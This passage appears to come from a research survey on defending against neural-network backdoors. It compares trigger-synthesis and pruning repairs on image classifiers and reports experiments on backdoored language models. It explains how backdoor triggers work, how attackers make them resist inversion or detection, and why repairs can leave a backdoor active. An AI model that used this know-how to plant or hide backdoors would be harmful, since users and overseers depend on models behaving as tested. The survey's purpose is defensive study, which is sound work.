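which depends on the size of the weights and on the sign of the gradient. The score $\xi_{l,i}$ ignores both. In the road-sign model, weakening the filter that detects the yellow square would lower the loss on triggered stop signs, but so would strengthening the filter that reads the word STOP. Both filters can therefore have large scores, and pruning the second would make things worse.

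It helps that the method sums the gradients over all the variants before taking absolute values. The yellow square is on every image and always pushes the model towards "speed limit", so the gradients for its filter should mostly point the same way and add up. The gradients for the STOP filter come mainly from stop signs. This difference should be clearer when the images are more varied, which is a reason to expect trouble with only ten.

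### Which trigger the experiments probably used

Dunnett and colleagues tested BadNets, Blended, the low-frequency attack (LF) and BPP, which reduces the number of pixel levels. Each attack had one target class and put the trigger in 10% of the training data. They used two network architectures on CIFAR-10 and four on German traffic signs, with clean sets of 2, 10 and 100 samples per class.

They repeated each repair five times with different clean images. All five runs seem to have started from the same backdoored model, since each attack has only one set of figures before repair. The reported spread therefore reflects the choice of clean images but not differences between backdoored models.

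The researchers seem to have given the method the attacker's real triggers, not synthesised ones. The paper says the variants contain the attacker's trigger, and the researchers had the real triggers because they planted the backdoors themselves with BackdoorBench and needed the triggers to measure attack success rate (ASR). The evaluation also doesn't name a synthesis method, give settings for one or measure how closely any synthetic trigger matched the attacker's.

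If so, the results are for a defender who can synthesise the trigger perfectly. They can show how useful the attacker's trigger is for choosing filters, but not whether BAERASER, ABS or SmoothInv could have supplied it. The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because the others worked without the trigger. Poor synthesis also can't explain the cases where gradient pruning failed.

### Results on CIFAR-10

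The table compares gradient pruning with adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which uses only clean images. The network is PreAct-ResNet-18, and the figures are averages over five runs. Before repair, ASR ranged from 94.76% to 99.93% and ACC ranged from 91.46% to 93.61%.

| Attack | SPC | Gradient pruning: ASR | RA | ACC | ANP: ASR | RA | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 13.19% | 78.97% | 88.82% | 2.38% | 83.58% | 84.38% |
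| BadNets | 10 | 8.72% | 83.71% | 90.02% | 0.10% | 86.47% | 84.15% |
| BadNets | 100 | 7.30% | 86.07% | 90.91% | 0.02% | 88.31% | 84.99% |
| Blended | 2 | 31.51% | 46.31% | 85.60% | 47.13% | 34.66% | 86.82% |
| Blended | 10 | 8.29% | 67.63% | 89.01% | 12.36% | 54.36% | 86.03% |
| Blended | 100 | 3.33% | 72.03% | 88.85% | 3.59% | 60.05% | 86.62% |
| LF | 2 | 37.49% | 57.02% | 89.80% | 33.79% | 54.95% | 86.75% |
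| LF | 10 | 11.84% | 80.23% | 90.57% | 1.19% | 81.47% | 86.23% |
| LF | 100 | 1.85% | 89.98% | 91.84% | 0.25% | 85.69% | 86.61% |
| BPP | 2 | 47.68% | 46.77% | 90.32% | 2.27% | 76.71% | 84.48% |
| BPP | 10 | 37.56% | 56.51% | 91.47% | 0.84% | 77.85% | 85.22% |
| BPP | 100 | 43.55% | 51.19% | 91.74% | 0.21% | 79.10% | 85.64% |

Blended is the best case for gradient pruning. The method's ASR was lower than ANP's at every budget, and its recovery accuracy (RA) was 12 to 13 points higher. The difference in ACC explains little of the gap in RA, since it was at most three points, and ANP had the higher ACC at 2 SPC. Having the trigger available for pruning seems to have helped the model classify the images underneath it correctly.

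The paper reports an ASR of 3.33% at 100 SPC with a standard deviation of 8.64 points, but one of these numbers is probably a misprint. Five results that average 3.33% and can't be negative have a standard deviation of at most 7.45 points.

The LF results are less clear. At 100 SPC, gradient pruning had an RA about four points above ANP's, but its ACC was also five points higher, so the higher RA may just reflect a better classifier. At 2 SPC, both methods left the trigger working on more than a third of the images. For BadNets, ANP had the better ASR and RA at every budget, without access to the patch. Gradient pruning kept two to six points more clean accuracy than ANP in 11 of the 12 rows.

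Gradient pruning clearly failed against BPP. With 100 images per class and a variant of each, the trigger still worked 43.55% of the time, slightly more often than with ten images per class. ANP kept the trigger's success rate below 3% throughout. The standard deviations for gradient pruning were between 20 and 31 percentage points, so the outcome depended heavily on which clean images the defender had.

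This failure is odd, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images, without the variants, left BPP with an ASR of 2% to 3% at every budget. At 100 SPC it also raised RA to 86.97%. Gradient pruning ends with fine-tuning that also uses correctly labelled triggered images, so one would expect it to do at least as well. For BadNets at 100 SPC, the gap was smaller but in the same direction, with an ASR of 1.81% after ordinary fine-tuning and 7.30% after gradient pruning.

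Dunnett and colleagues mention BPP as an exception but don't explain it. Their fine-tuning step may change the model less than the standard version does, because it ends once the validation loss stops improving. The variants for BPP may also have differed from the triggered test images, in which case the assumption about real triggers would be wrong for this attack.

For Blended and LF, plain fine-tuning hardly worked, leaving ASRs of 96.32% and 75.14% at 100 SPC. The rest of the method evidently mattered, but the results cover only the finished repair, not the model after pruning alone or after fine-tuning on the variants without pruning. Wang and colleagues had already removed BadNets backdoors from several models with that kind of fine-tuning alone, so comparing it with the full method would have been the most useful test of the gradient criterion.

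FT-SAM, the stronger form of fine-tuning, usually had a lower ASR than gradient pruning, but at 2 SPC its ACC collapsed for other attacks as well as Blended. It fell to about 40% for BadNets and LF, and to 69% for BPP, while the ACC of gradient pruning never fell below 85%. With 20 images, pruning with known triggers was much safer than FT-SAM, though it often left part of the backdoor behind.

### Other networks and traffic signs

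On VGG-19, an older architecture, the CIFAR-10 results were similar but less favourable to gradient pruning. At 100 SPC, gradient pruning reduced Blended's attack success rate to 2.29%, with an RA of 73.14%, compared with an RA of 65.17% for ANP. But at 10 SPC it left Blended at 24.08%, compared with 5.81% for ANP, with almost the same RA. BadNets was still at 26.22% at 100 SPC, and BPP was at 22.04%, about half its level on the other network.

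The LF results on VGG-19 are almost useless for judging removal, because the backdoor did not work properly even before any repair. Its ASR was only 13.07%, and the model already classified 82.38% of triggered images correctly. ACC was also unusually low, at 83.57%, so the training may have gone badly. The paper's scatter plots of the CIFAR-10 results still include these cases, which look like successful repairs for nearly every method.

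For traffic signs, Dunnett and colleagues compared only gradient pruning, ANP and FT-SAM, the three methods that had done best on CIFAR-10. On PreAct-ResNet-18 and VGG-19, they report that gradient pruning removed backdoors effectively and varied less than the other two. All three methods struggled on EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large, although gradient pruning was the most robust on MobileNet at 100 SPC. They claim only that the gradients contain useful information, not that gradient pruning is better overall than ANP or FT-SAM. That is a fair reading of the results, but gradient pruning relied on a trigger that the other two methods didn't need.

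### Editing a model with and without the trigger

Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, measured the trigger's value more directly by running the same repair method with and without the trigger. The method changes weights without computing any gradients.

The defender passes a small set of images through the model and records the average outputs of the layers in its second half. In the known-trigger version, the images carry the attacker's trigger, and in the unknown-trigger version they are clean. The defender then reverses the sign of these outputs and rescales them in each layer to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying the weights by the result,

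$$\theta_l \leftarrow \theta_l\cdot A_l,$$

weakens those linked to strong responses and strengthens those linked to weak ones. The mean of 1 is meant to keep the overall size of the weights about the same.

On CIFAR-10, using 512 images and a ResNet-18 with a white-patch backdoor, this edit cut ASR from 94.53% to 0.0% when it used the trigger and to 0.3% when it did not. ASR fell because the edited model had almost entirely stopped predicting "bird", the backdoor's target class. It recognised 0.0% of ordinary bird photographs when the edit used the trigger and 0.14% when it did not.

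Hsieh and colleagues therefore add a short repair. In the unknown-trigger version, the defender fine-tunes the edited model for one pass on the clean images. In the known-trigger version, the defender also fine-tunes it for one pass on the triggered copies. The table shows the results after this repair, averaged over three runs. The first row is for handwritten digits and the others are for CIFAR-10.

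| Model | ASR before | Known trigger: ASR | ACC | Target-class accuracy | Unknown trigger: ASR | ACC | Target-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, digits | 99.99% | 0.41% | 97.77% | 96.09% | 67.30% | 97.31% | 98.13% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.53% | 9.79% | 59.87% | 42.07% | 23.09% | 61.83% | 55.02% |
| VGG-16 | 96.25% | 4.36% | 70.15% | 65.50% | 92.17% | 72.23% | 57.83% |
| MobileNetV3 (small) | 95.67% | 26.28% | 50.63% | 49.18% | 84.69% | 51.05% | 46.51% |
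| EfficientNetV2-S | 89.74% | 6.82% | 31.51% | 7.94% | 1.71% | 31.41% | 4.60% |

On VGG-16, fine-tuning on clean images alone restored recognition of birds, the target class, but also restored the backdoor. The same happened to a lesser degree on MobileNet. Adding triggered copies of those images let the model relearn birds without confusing them with the patch. EfficientNet is the exception, but only because neither version of fine-tuning restored more than 8% of the target class.

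The known-trigger version also has an extra pass of fine-tuning, and it holds fixed some running averages that the other version updates during the edit. These differences could explain part of the gap, though they seem unlikely to explain 4% against 92%. Hsieh and colleagues compare only the true trigger with no trigger, so the experiment doesn't show how well a synthesised trigger would work. They also didn't measure RA.

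Their claim that a handful of images is enough needs a similar caveat. With five images and a known trigger, they report that the edit scored 92.51 out of 100, compared with 80.69 for BAERASER with 500 images. The score combines the fall in ASR with ACC, and in a ten-class dataset, misclassifying every image of one class lowers ACC by at most about ten points. The edited model classified none of the target-class images correctly, while BAERASER's model classified about a third of them correctly.

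### Working without backdoor data

Dunnett and colleagues set a stricter rule in their survey, written later the same year. To compare removal methods fairly, they allowed the defender the model and a small clean set but no backdoor data. Neural Cleanse, MESA and BAERASER still qualify because they make their own triggered images from the model. Gradient pruning would qualify only if the defender synthesised the variants. It isn't among the 18 methods surveyed, but the rule may not be the reason, since the survey was also limited to papers from highly ranked venues.

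*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMS (invertible masking using selection), which uses image changes it computes in place of the attacker's trigger. IMS learns two versions of the network. One should keep the ordinary classifier and lose the backdoor, and the other should do the opposite.

Each filter has two learned numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $a$, decides which version keeps the filter, and the second, $s$, decides whether they share it:

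$$a'=\sigma\big(k(a-0.5)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(0.5-a)\big),\qquad \bar a'=\sigma\big(k(0.5-a)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(a-0.5)\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, and a large $k$ makes the rise abrupt. If $a$ is 0.9, the mask value $a'$ is about 1 and the inverse value $\bar a'$ is about $s$. The first version therefore keeps the filter, while the second loses it if $s$ is near 0 and keeps it if $s$ is near 1. Most filters need to be shared, because splitting the whole network could leave either half without a working path from image to answer.

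IMS first sets the masks so that the first version agrees with the original model on clean images and the second doesn't. It then looks for a separate change $\delta$ to each clean image that solves

$$\min_\delta\; -\log\big(1-\langle\hat p,p\rangle\big)-\log\langle\hat p,\hat p_{\text{inv}}\rangle.$$

$p$ and $\hat p$ are the original model's class probabilities before and after the change, and $\hat p_{\text{inv}}$ are the second version's probabilities after it. The angle brackets multiply two sets of probabilities class by class and add the products, so the result is large when both sets favour the same class. The change must therefore alter the original model's answer in a way that still works without the filters for ordinary classification, as a planted trigger should. IMS then adjusts the masks so that the first version gives the changed image its original answer.

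Dunnett and colleagues tested IMS in the same 288 attack scenarios as the survey. The table gives medians in per cent, using the survey's measures of lost clean accuracy (ARR) and failure to restore triggered images (RDR). Lower values are better.

| Method | 2 SPC: ASR | RDR | ARR | 10 SPC: ASR | RDR | ARR | 100 SPC: ASR | RDR | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMS | 5.6 | 38.9 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 28.5 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 21.2 | 6.5 |
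| ANP | 51.4 | 65.8 | 0.0 | 25.2 | 58.5 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 56.9 | 0.0 |
| FT-SAM | 4.6 | 55.3 | 19.0 | 4.8 | 33.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| SAU | 1.9 | 57.7 | 23.5 | 2.0 | 42.1 | 11.6 | 2.3 | 37.1 | 4.5 |

With few images, IMS returned more triggered images to their true classes than any of the nine methods it was compared with, but it also lost more clean accuracy. At 2 SPC its median loss was 17.3%, while none of the others lost more than 8.6%, though Dunnett and colleagues call the extra loss marginal compared with other pruning methods. Despite its near-perfect results on BPP, ANP often left the backdoor working across the wider range of attacks, datasets and networks in the table.

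Gradient pruning wasn't one of the nine methods, so there is no direct measure of how much worse the repair is without the real trigger. There is some evidence that the substitutes resembled it in effect, since in most scenarios the classifier put the altered images in the attacker's target class more often than chance would predict, even though IMS doesn't use the identity of that class. The repair also tended to work better when more of the images landed there. The researchers could count these images because they had planted the backdoors themselves, but a defender who doesn't know the target class can't.

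## What makes a synthesised trigger faithful and where synthesis fails

Gradient pruning depends on faithful synthesis, but Dunnett and colleagues don't define that term. A synthesised trigger can match the attacker's in at least four ways, and matching in one way doesn't guarantee matching in the others.

### Four tests of faithfulness

| Test | What a faithful trigger does | Usual measure | Needs the attacker's trigger? |
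|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | Looks like the attacker's trigger and sits in the same place | Pictures side by side, or the overlap of the two masks | Yes |
| Success | Sends clean images to the target class | Attack success rate (ASR) of the synthesised trigger | No |
| Shared features | Changes the same values inside the network | Comparison of activations | Yes |
| Repair transfer | Leads to a repair that also disables the attacker's trigger | ASR of the attacker's trigger after the repair | Yes |

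The defender ultimately wants repair transfer, and the other tests matter mainly as evidence about it. A defender who has only the model and some clean images can run only the success test. Researchers can run all four because they usually plant the backdoors themselves.

Most papers on synthesis, including *UNICORN*, report success. Researchers often judge by eye how closely a synthesised trigger resembles the real one. The F1 score that Guo and colleagues calculated for TABOR is more exact, but it only makes sense for a patch. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), which introduced DECREE, compares patterns by size and position. The real trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. The patterns recovered from backdoored encoders clustered towards that corner, while those from clean encoders used far more pixels and were scattered over almost the whole image.

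Researchers seldom measure whether a synthesised trigger uses the same features as the attacker's trigger. FeatureRE and UNICORN both constrain the features that a synthesised trigger may use, because real triggers tend to leave recognisable traces in those features, but a pattern can satisfy these constraints without using the same features as the attacker's trigger.

### A pattern that works without using the backdoor

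A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that makes a model misclassify most of the images it is added to, even if nobody has tampered with the model. A backdoored model can also be vulnerable to such perturbations, so a trigger search may find one of them instead of the trigger.

Suppose the last layer of the road-sign model uses three features to choose between "speed limit" and "stop". Feature $s$ detects the yellow square, $r$ detects a red ring, and $w$ detects the word STOP. With invented weights, the difference between the two class scores is

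$$4s+2r-3w,$$

and the model answers "speed limit" if the difference is positive.

| Image | $s$ | $r$ | $w$ | Difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | Stop |
| Stop sign with the yellow square | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Speed limit |
| Stop sign with the universal perturbation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | Speed limit |

Both patterns pass the success test, but the perturbation never activates the square detector. Suppose the defender fine-tunes the model on stop signs with the perturbation, labelled "stop". The gradient for each weight is proportional to the feature it multiplies, which is zero for the square detector here, so its weight of 4 doesn't change. Training might reduce the weight on the red ring from 2 to 1, which lowers the difference for the perturbed sign to −0.5. The repair would look successful to the defender, but the yellow square would still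 give a difference of +1.

Training on the wrong pattern can also help by accident. The word detector is partly active on the perturbed sign, so training may strengthen its weight too. If that weight went from −3 to −5, the yellow square would no longer change the answer.

A high success rate doesn't rule out such patterns in practice. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes patches that fool clean object detectors more than 50% of the time. Some backdoored detectors react only to patches almost identical to the attacker's, and the patches recovered from them often work only 50% to 70% of the time. The two ranges overlap, so the scanner ODSCAN also uses the detector's confidence score for each object.

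A defender can at least test whether a pattern relies on ordinary features. Ex-Ray, another method from the TrojAI programme, starts with clean images of two classes, such as stop signs and speed-limit signs. It looks for the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between the two classes, make the model mistake each class for the other. It then does the same for plain stop signs and stop signs with the recovered pattern. If the two sets of neurons mostly overlap, Ex-Ray classifies the pattern as natural.

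In the example above, the perturbation relies on the red ring and the word STOP, which also distinguish real speed-limit signs from stop signs, so Ex-Ray should reject it. The yellow square relies on a separate feature. According to Reese and colleagues, Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and Neural Cleanse by 25%. Ex-Ray can rule out a natural pattern, but it can't confirm that the remaining pattern is the attacker's.

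### A real and a synthesised trigger on the same model

*Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence on all four tests, though only for one model. Xu, Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a classifier of German traffic signs, using a small square as the trigger, and recovered a trigger with the Neural Cleanse search. They judged the recovered trigger by eye to be very similar to the original.

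The largest output of the last convolutional layer rose with either trigger, and heat maps showed the model relying on the part of the image that contained it. This is weaker evidence of a shared internal effect than showing that both triggers excite the same neurons.

They then pruned the neurons whose outputs exceeded a threshold. A lower threshold removes more neurons.

| Threshold | Clean accuracy (ACC) | ASR of the real trigger | ASR of the synthesised trigger |
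|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 96.91% | 81.61% | 74.36% |
| 7 | 95.21% | 48.42% | 40.87% |
| 6 | 91.38% | 42.99% | 35.90% |

At a threshold of 7, the real trigger's ASR fell by 33.2 percentage points and the synthesised trigger's by 33.5. The synthesised trigger was therefore a good guide to the repair's effect on the real one, even though the repair was poor. When Xu and colleagues put both triggers on the same image, the ASR was the same as with the synthesised trigger alone, probably because the synthesised patch covered the real one.

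In the Trojan Attack model that Wang and colleagues pruned, by contrast, the real trigger still usually worked after the recovered one had mostly stopped working. Before the repair, that recovered trigger had worked more than 97.5% of the time, compared with 74.36% for the one on the traffic-sign model. The trigger with the higher success rate was a much worse guide to the repair, and a defender could not have known this from the success test.

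### Which triggers break which assumptions

The search follows gradients that lower the loss for the candidate class. Both ordinary images of that class and images with the trigger have a low loss. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) argue in *BEAGLE* that the triggered images can occupy such a small, isolated region that gradients from a clean image lead towards the ordinary ones. Assumptions about the trigger's form steer the search towards the triggered region, but can steer it away if they are wrong.

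Cheng and colleagues tested scanners on five kinds of backdoor. For each kind, they mixed 20 backdoored models with 20 clean ones and recorded how often each scanner classified a model correctly. The triggers included a patch that worked on images of every class, a patch that worked only on images of one class, and the photo filters Nashville and Toaster.

| Scanner | Patch, every class | Patch, one class | Nashville | Toaster | WaNet |
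|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
| ABS, set up for filters | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| BEAGLE | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, with a standard error of about eight percentage points for 40 models, so Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing on the one-class patch and the two filters.

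The filters change the whole image, as do Blended and the low-frequency attack (LF), so all of them break the assumption of a small mask. Neural Cleanse penalises every pixel it changes, so its search is strongly biased against the real trigger. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, an ordinary mask search did little better than guessing on a faint reflection, which resembles Blended, and on a change to the image's frequencies, which is closer to LF. UNICORN recovered working triggers for Blended models, so synthesising a trigger that covers the whole image is possible.

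Searching for one pattern that works on every image may fail against the input-aware attack (IAB), which was designed so that no such pattern exists. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. FeatureRE, which doesn't require a fixed pixel pattern, did well in tests that included IAB. SSDT, a later attack described in *BAN*, also varies the trigger with the image, and it breaks a second assumption because its triggers work only on images from certain source classes.

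WaNet moves parts of the image instead of adding or replacing a pattern. For an ImageNet model with a WaNet backdoor, Neural Cleanse found a pattern that worked, but it was as large as a natural object. Pasting a cat on a photograph can also make a model classify it as "cat", so a pattern of that size isn't suspicious. ABS can also search for filters, which it represents as linear changes to the pixel values, but the filter it recovered for the same model worked only 20% of the time.

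The filter version of ABS also makes a narrow assumption, that the trigger changes the image linearly. It detected Nashville backdoors with 90% accuracy, because Nashville is a linear change, but Toaster backdoors with only 60%. Cheng and colleagues point out that many scanners try different settings until one works, which helps only if one of the settings fits the attack.

All-to-all attacks break the assumption of a single target class. On a ten-class dataset, the attacker's trigger sends images from only one of the other nine classes to any given target. That is about 11% of the images from those nine classes, so a search that requires 99% success will reject the trigger. A defender could search each pair of classes separately, but then every class would have a small mask and none would be an outlier.

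Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that works on every class, and its accuracy was 53% on patches that work on only one. ABS scanned each pair of classes and reached 83%. Wang and colleagues found that the outlier test also becomes unreliable when many classes have triggers of their own.

A defender may also wrongly assume that each target class has only one trigger. Wang and colleagues needed three rounds of synthesis and repair to remove nine triggers for the same class. Reese and colleagues list multiple triggers for one target among the known weaknesses of trigger inversion.

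The opposite problem arises when a trigger has several parts that must appear together. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that inversion has significant difficulties with these composite triggers. In one attack on models that answer questions about pictures, the backdoor needs both a patch in the image and a particular word in the question, and a search for either alone gets little guidance. TIJO, which searches for both together, raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) from 60% to 92%.

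### Starting from a few triggered images

BEAGLE did best in these tests because it had examples of the attacks. Cheng and colleagues assume that the defender has ten triggered images saved from an attack caught in use, along with the backdoored model, about 100 clean images, the victim and target classes, and a pre-trained image generator.

BEAGLE splits each triggered image $\hat{x}$ into a clean image and a trigger. For a trigger that mixes a pattern $\Delta$ into the image through a mask $m$, the clean image is

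$$x=\frac{\hat{x}-m\Delta}{1-m}.$$

The method starts with poor guesses for the mask and pattern, uses them to estimate the clean image, and then uses that estimate to improve the mask and pattern. Where $m$ is 1, as under an opaque sticker, the original pixels are gone and the formula fails, so the image generator has to supply plausible replacements.

For filters and warps, BEAGLE describes each pixel of the triggered image as a weighted sum of the nine pixels around the same position in the clean image, plus a constant. The weights can differ from place to place, so they can represent a warp as well as a colour change.

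In either case, the recovered trigger must make the classifier assign the clean images to the target class, and the recovered clean image must get its true label. Together they must also reproduce the image the defender started with. This last condition directly checks that the recovered trigger resembles the real one, and the check is impossible without a triggered image. The recovered triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96%, compared with 45% for Februus, an older method that locates a trigger in an image and paints over it.

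A trigger recovered from one model is usually not the trigger of another, even if both attackers used the same technique. When Cheng and colleagues pasted recovered triggers on images for other models, they identified the backdoored ones with 55% to 83% accuracy. For the results in the table, BEAGLE uses the examples more generally. It summarises the size, position and colours of the recovered triggers and makes a new search favour triggers with similar properties. The examples came from three backdoored models of each type.

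For a defender who has caught an attack, BEAGLE could also supply the backdoor variants that gradient pruning needs.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

The largest test of trigger inversion is TrojAI, which ran competitions where the organisers hid which models had backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that inversion methods performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds, and give results for 17. They consider inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, particularly as the models became larger.

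Five of the 17 rounds used image classifiers, and the best AUC in each was between 86% and 93%. In three of these rounds, one team's methods reached only 61% to 71%. The competition also scored cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes and is better when lower. Always answering "50%" would score 0.69. That team scored 6.19 in one round, so it must often have been confident and wrong.

These results concern detection, so they don't show how closely the recovered triggers matched the real ones. A scanner can correctly flag a model as backdoored even if it recovers a different pattern. For example, TopoTrigger recovers several candidate patches and passes their shape, colour and success rate to a second classifier. This classifier is trained on models already known to be clean or backdoored, which a defender with only one suspect model doesn't have. The classifier's accuracy rose by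 about 10% with each tenfold increase in training models.

The competition was also easier than real use in that, according to Cheng and colleagues, the organisers announced the types of trigger, their range of sizes and their possible positions before each round. At least one of the methods counted in the results, for agents that play a simple game, doesn't reconstruct a trigger.

Reese and colleagues say that inversion assumes a consistent trigger with a small effect on the model's features, and that it can fail if the trigger resembles something found in harmless images. It also needs a lot of computation and careful tuning. For object detectors, where the search must consider every object in a picture, scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took an average of 50 hours per model. ODSCAN met the competition's ten-minute limit by concentrating on the most promising objects and pairs of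 classes.

Attackers can also train models to resist inversion. Reese and colleagues describe one such attack that evaded gradient-based searches and remained effective, and *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* cites another. Against the backdoor introduced by Choudhary and colleagues, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of only 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing.

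### Planted triggers and natural features

A more basic difficulty is that a defender may have no way to test whether a trigger was planted or is a natural feature. To illustrate this, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats on some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels as "cat". The trained model then tended to classify images of other things as cats if they contained a hat. A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, and its label is correct, so a defender can't prove from the training image that someone tampered with it.

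An attacker may not need to plant a trigger, because some image features already act as one. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers can make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer".

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack. Some defences assume that triggered images look different from clean ones inside the network, but an attacker who knows the defence can avoid creating that difference. Others, including Neural Cleanse, assume a small trigger, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. A third group assumes that training on triggered images doesn't help the model classify clean ones, which can fail for clean-label attacks. Some methods guarantee safety by relying only on features found in more images than the attacker could alter, but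 useful features are often rare.

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be the average output for images with a certain feature when exactly $k$ training images contain it. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k),$$

the effect of one more example. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical algorithm uses a cheaper approximation, but it still needs the training set, so someone who has only downloaded the model can't use it.

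One argument for assuming that the trigger is the model's strongest feature is that otherwise some other feature would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to find the planted one first. A defender might reasonably disagree, because the attacker knows about the planted trigger, such as a yellow square, but may never have noticed that the model also overreacts to tennis balls.

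For repair, it may not matter much whether a trigger is planted or natural, because a model that a tennis ball can fool is unsafe either way. Reese and colleagues suggest that methods for finding backdoors can help correct such flaws. But natural features such as antlers are often useful for ordinary classification, so training the model to ignore them can reduce its accuracy. A greater danger is that the defender finds the antlers, repairs the model and stops looking while the planted trigger still works.

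### Whether reconstruction is harder than planting

Khaddaj and colleagues show that a defender needs assumptions, but they don't show how much computation it takes to reconstruct a trigger when those assumptions hold. Cryptography suggests that it could take too much to be practical. In a digital signature scheme, only the holder of the secret key can feasibly sign a message. If a backdoor had this property, only the attacker could make triggers that activate it, and a defender would have no practical way to synthesise one.

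Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker can't achieve this by mislabelling training data alone. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if an input $x$ carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker trains a model on a sample $S$ of inputs whose labels depend on $V$. Let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if model $M$ shows the backdoor behaviour on $x$. If the attack works, then

$$h_S(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

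agrees with $V(x)$ on nearly all inputs. Training has therefore produced a recogniser for the trigger. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training and expect an equally accurate recogniser. It follows that if a trigger is too hard for any feasible algorithm to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

The proof assumes that the defender has full access to the model, knows the training procedure, and has as many labelled observations as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution. In Dunnett and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data, or 5,000 images. For the theorem's guarantee to apply, a defender would need a comparable number of images already identified as triggered, but in most work on removal the defender has none.

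Kaneko treats obtaining these observations as a separate problem. For image classifiers, it is the more important one. The defender can already tell whether a given stop sign sets off the backdoor by checking whether the suspect model classifies it as "speed limit", but lacks a stop sign that gets this label because of the attacker's trigger.

The experiments used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined which inputs were triggered. When the rule depended on the number in a single secret position, the attacker's model recognised triggered inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a random secret combination of all 16 numbers, the accuracy of both stayed at about 50%. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples but couldn't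 apply the rule to new inputs.

In another experiment, closer to trigger synthesis, the backdoor fired only if a text contained every string in a secret set of up to ten. Kaneko used PICCOLO, a trigger-inversion method for text, to propose inputs, and labelled each one by checking whether it set off the backdoored model. The defender started with no triggered examples, but the search used the attacker's chosen output. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

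The theorem should also cover image attacks that work purely by mislabelling, such as BadNets and Blended, but Kaneko didn't test any. The theorem doesn't cover attackers who optimise the training inputs around a secret, tamper with the randomness used in training or edit the weights directly. Someone who downloads a model usually can't tell which of these methods the supplier used.

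## When the known trigger is unlearned but the backdoor remains

Suppose the defender of the road-sign model obtains the attacker's exact yellow square and trains the model to ignore it. The backdoor is then gone by the usual measure, attack success rate (ASR), which researchers compute with that square. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that the backdoor may remain, because other patterns can activate it. If they are right, even synthesising the trigger perfectly isn't enough to repair the model.

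### The backdoor direction

Their argument concerns the features that enter the network's last layer, 512 numbers per image in the networks they used. Let $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ be the average features of a set of clean images, and $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ the average for the same images with the trigger. The backdoor direction is the difference, scaled to length one:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\|_2}.$$

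A stop sign in the snow and a warning sign at dusk have very different features, but averaging the features of many signs leaves mainly what the yellow square adds to each one.

To check that $d$ captures the backdoor, the researchers shifted the features of 100 CIFAR-10 images along $d$ without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the shift was 60% as long as the one the real trigger causes, and to almost 100% at full length.

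The last layer gives class $k$ the score $w_k\cdot h(x)$, ignoring a constant, where $h(x)$ are the features and $w_k$ is the class's weight vector. Moving the features a distance $r$ along $d$ changes that score by $r\,(w_k\cdot d)$. In the backdoored model, $w_k\cdot d$ was large for the target class and small for the others. Any change to the image that moves the features along $d$ therefore raises the score for "speed limit" relative to the other classes, whether or not it looks like a yellow square.

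Many different pixel changes can produce the same shift along $d$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which the network compresses into 512 features. For small changes, the shift along $d$ is roughly a weighted sum of the changes to the pixel values, so fixing the shift still leaves 3,071 values free to vary. Abad and colleagues call the patterns that produce this shift alternative triggers.

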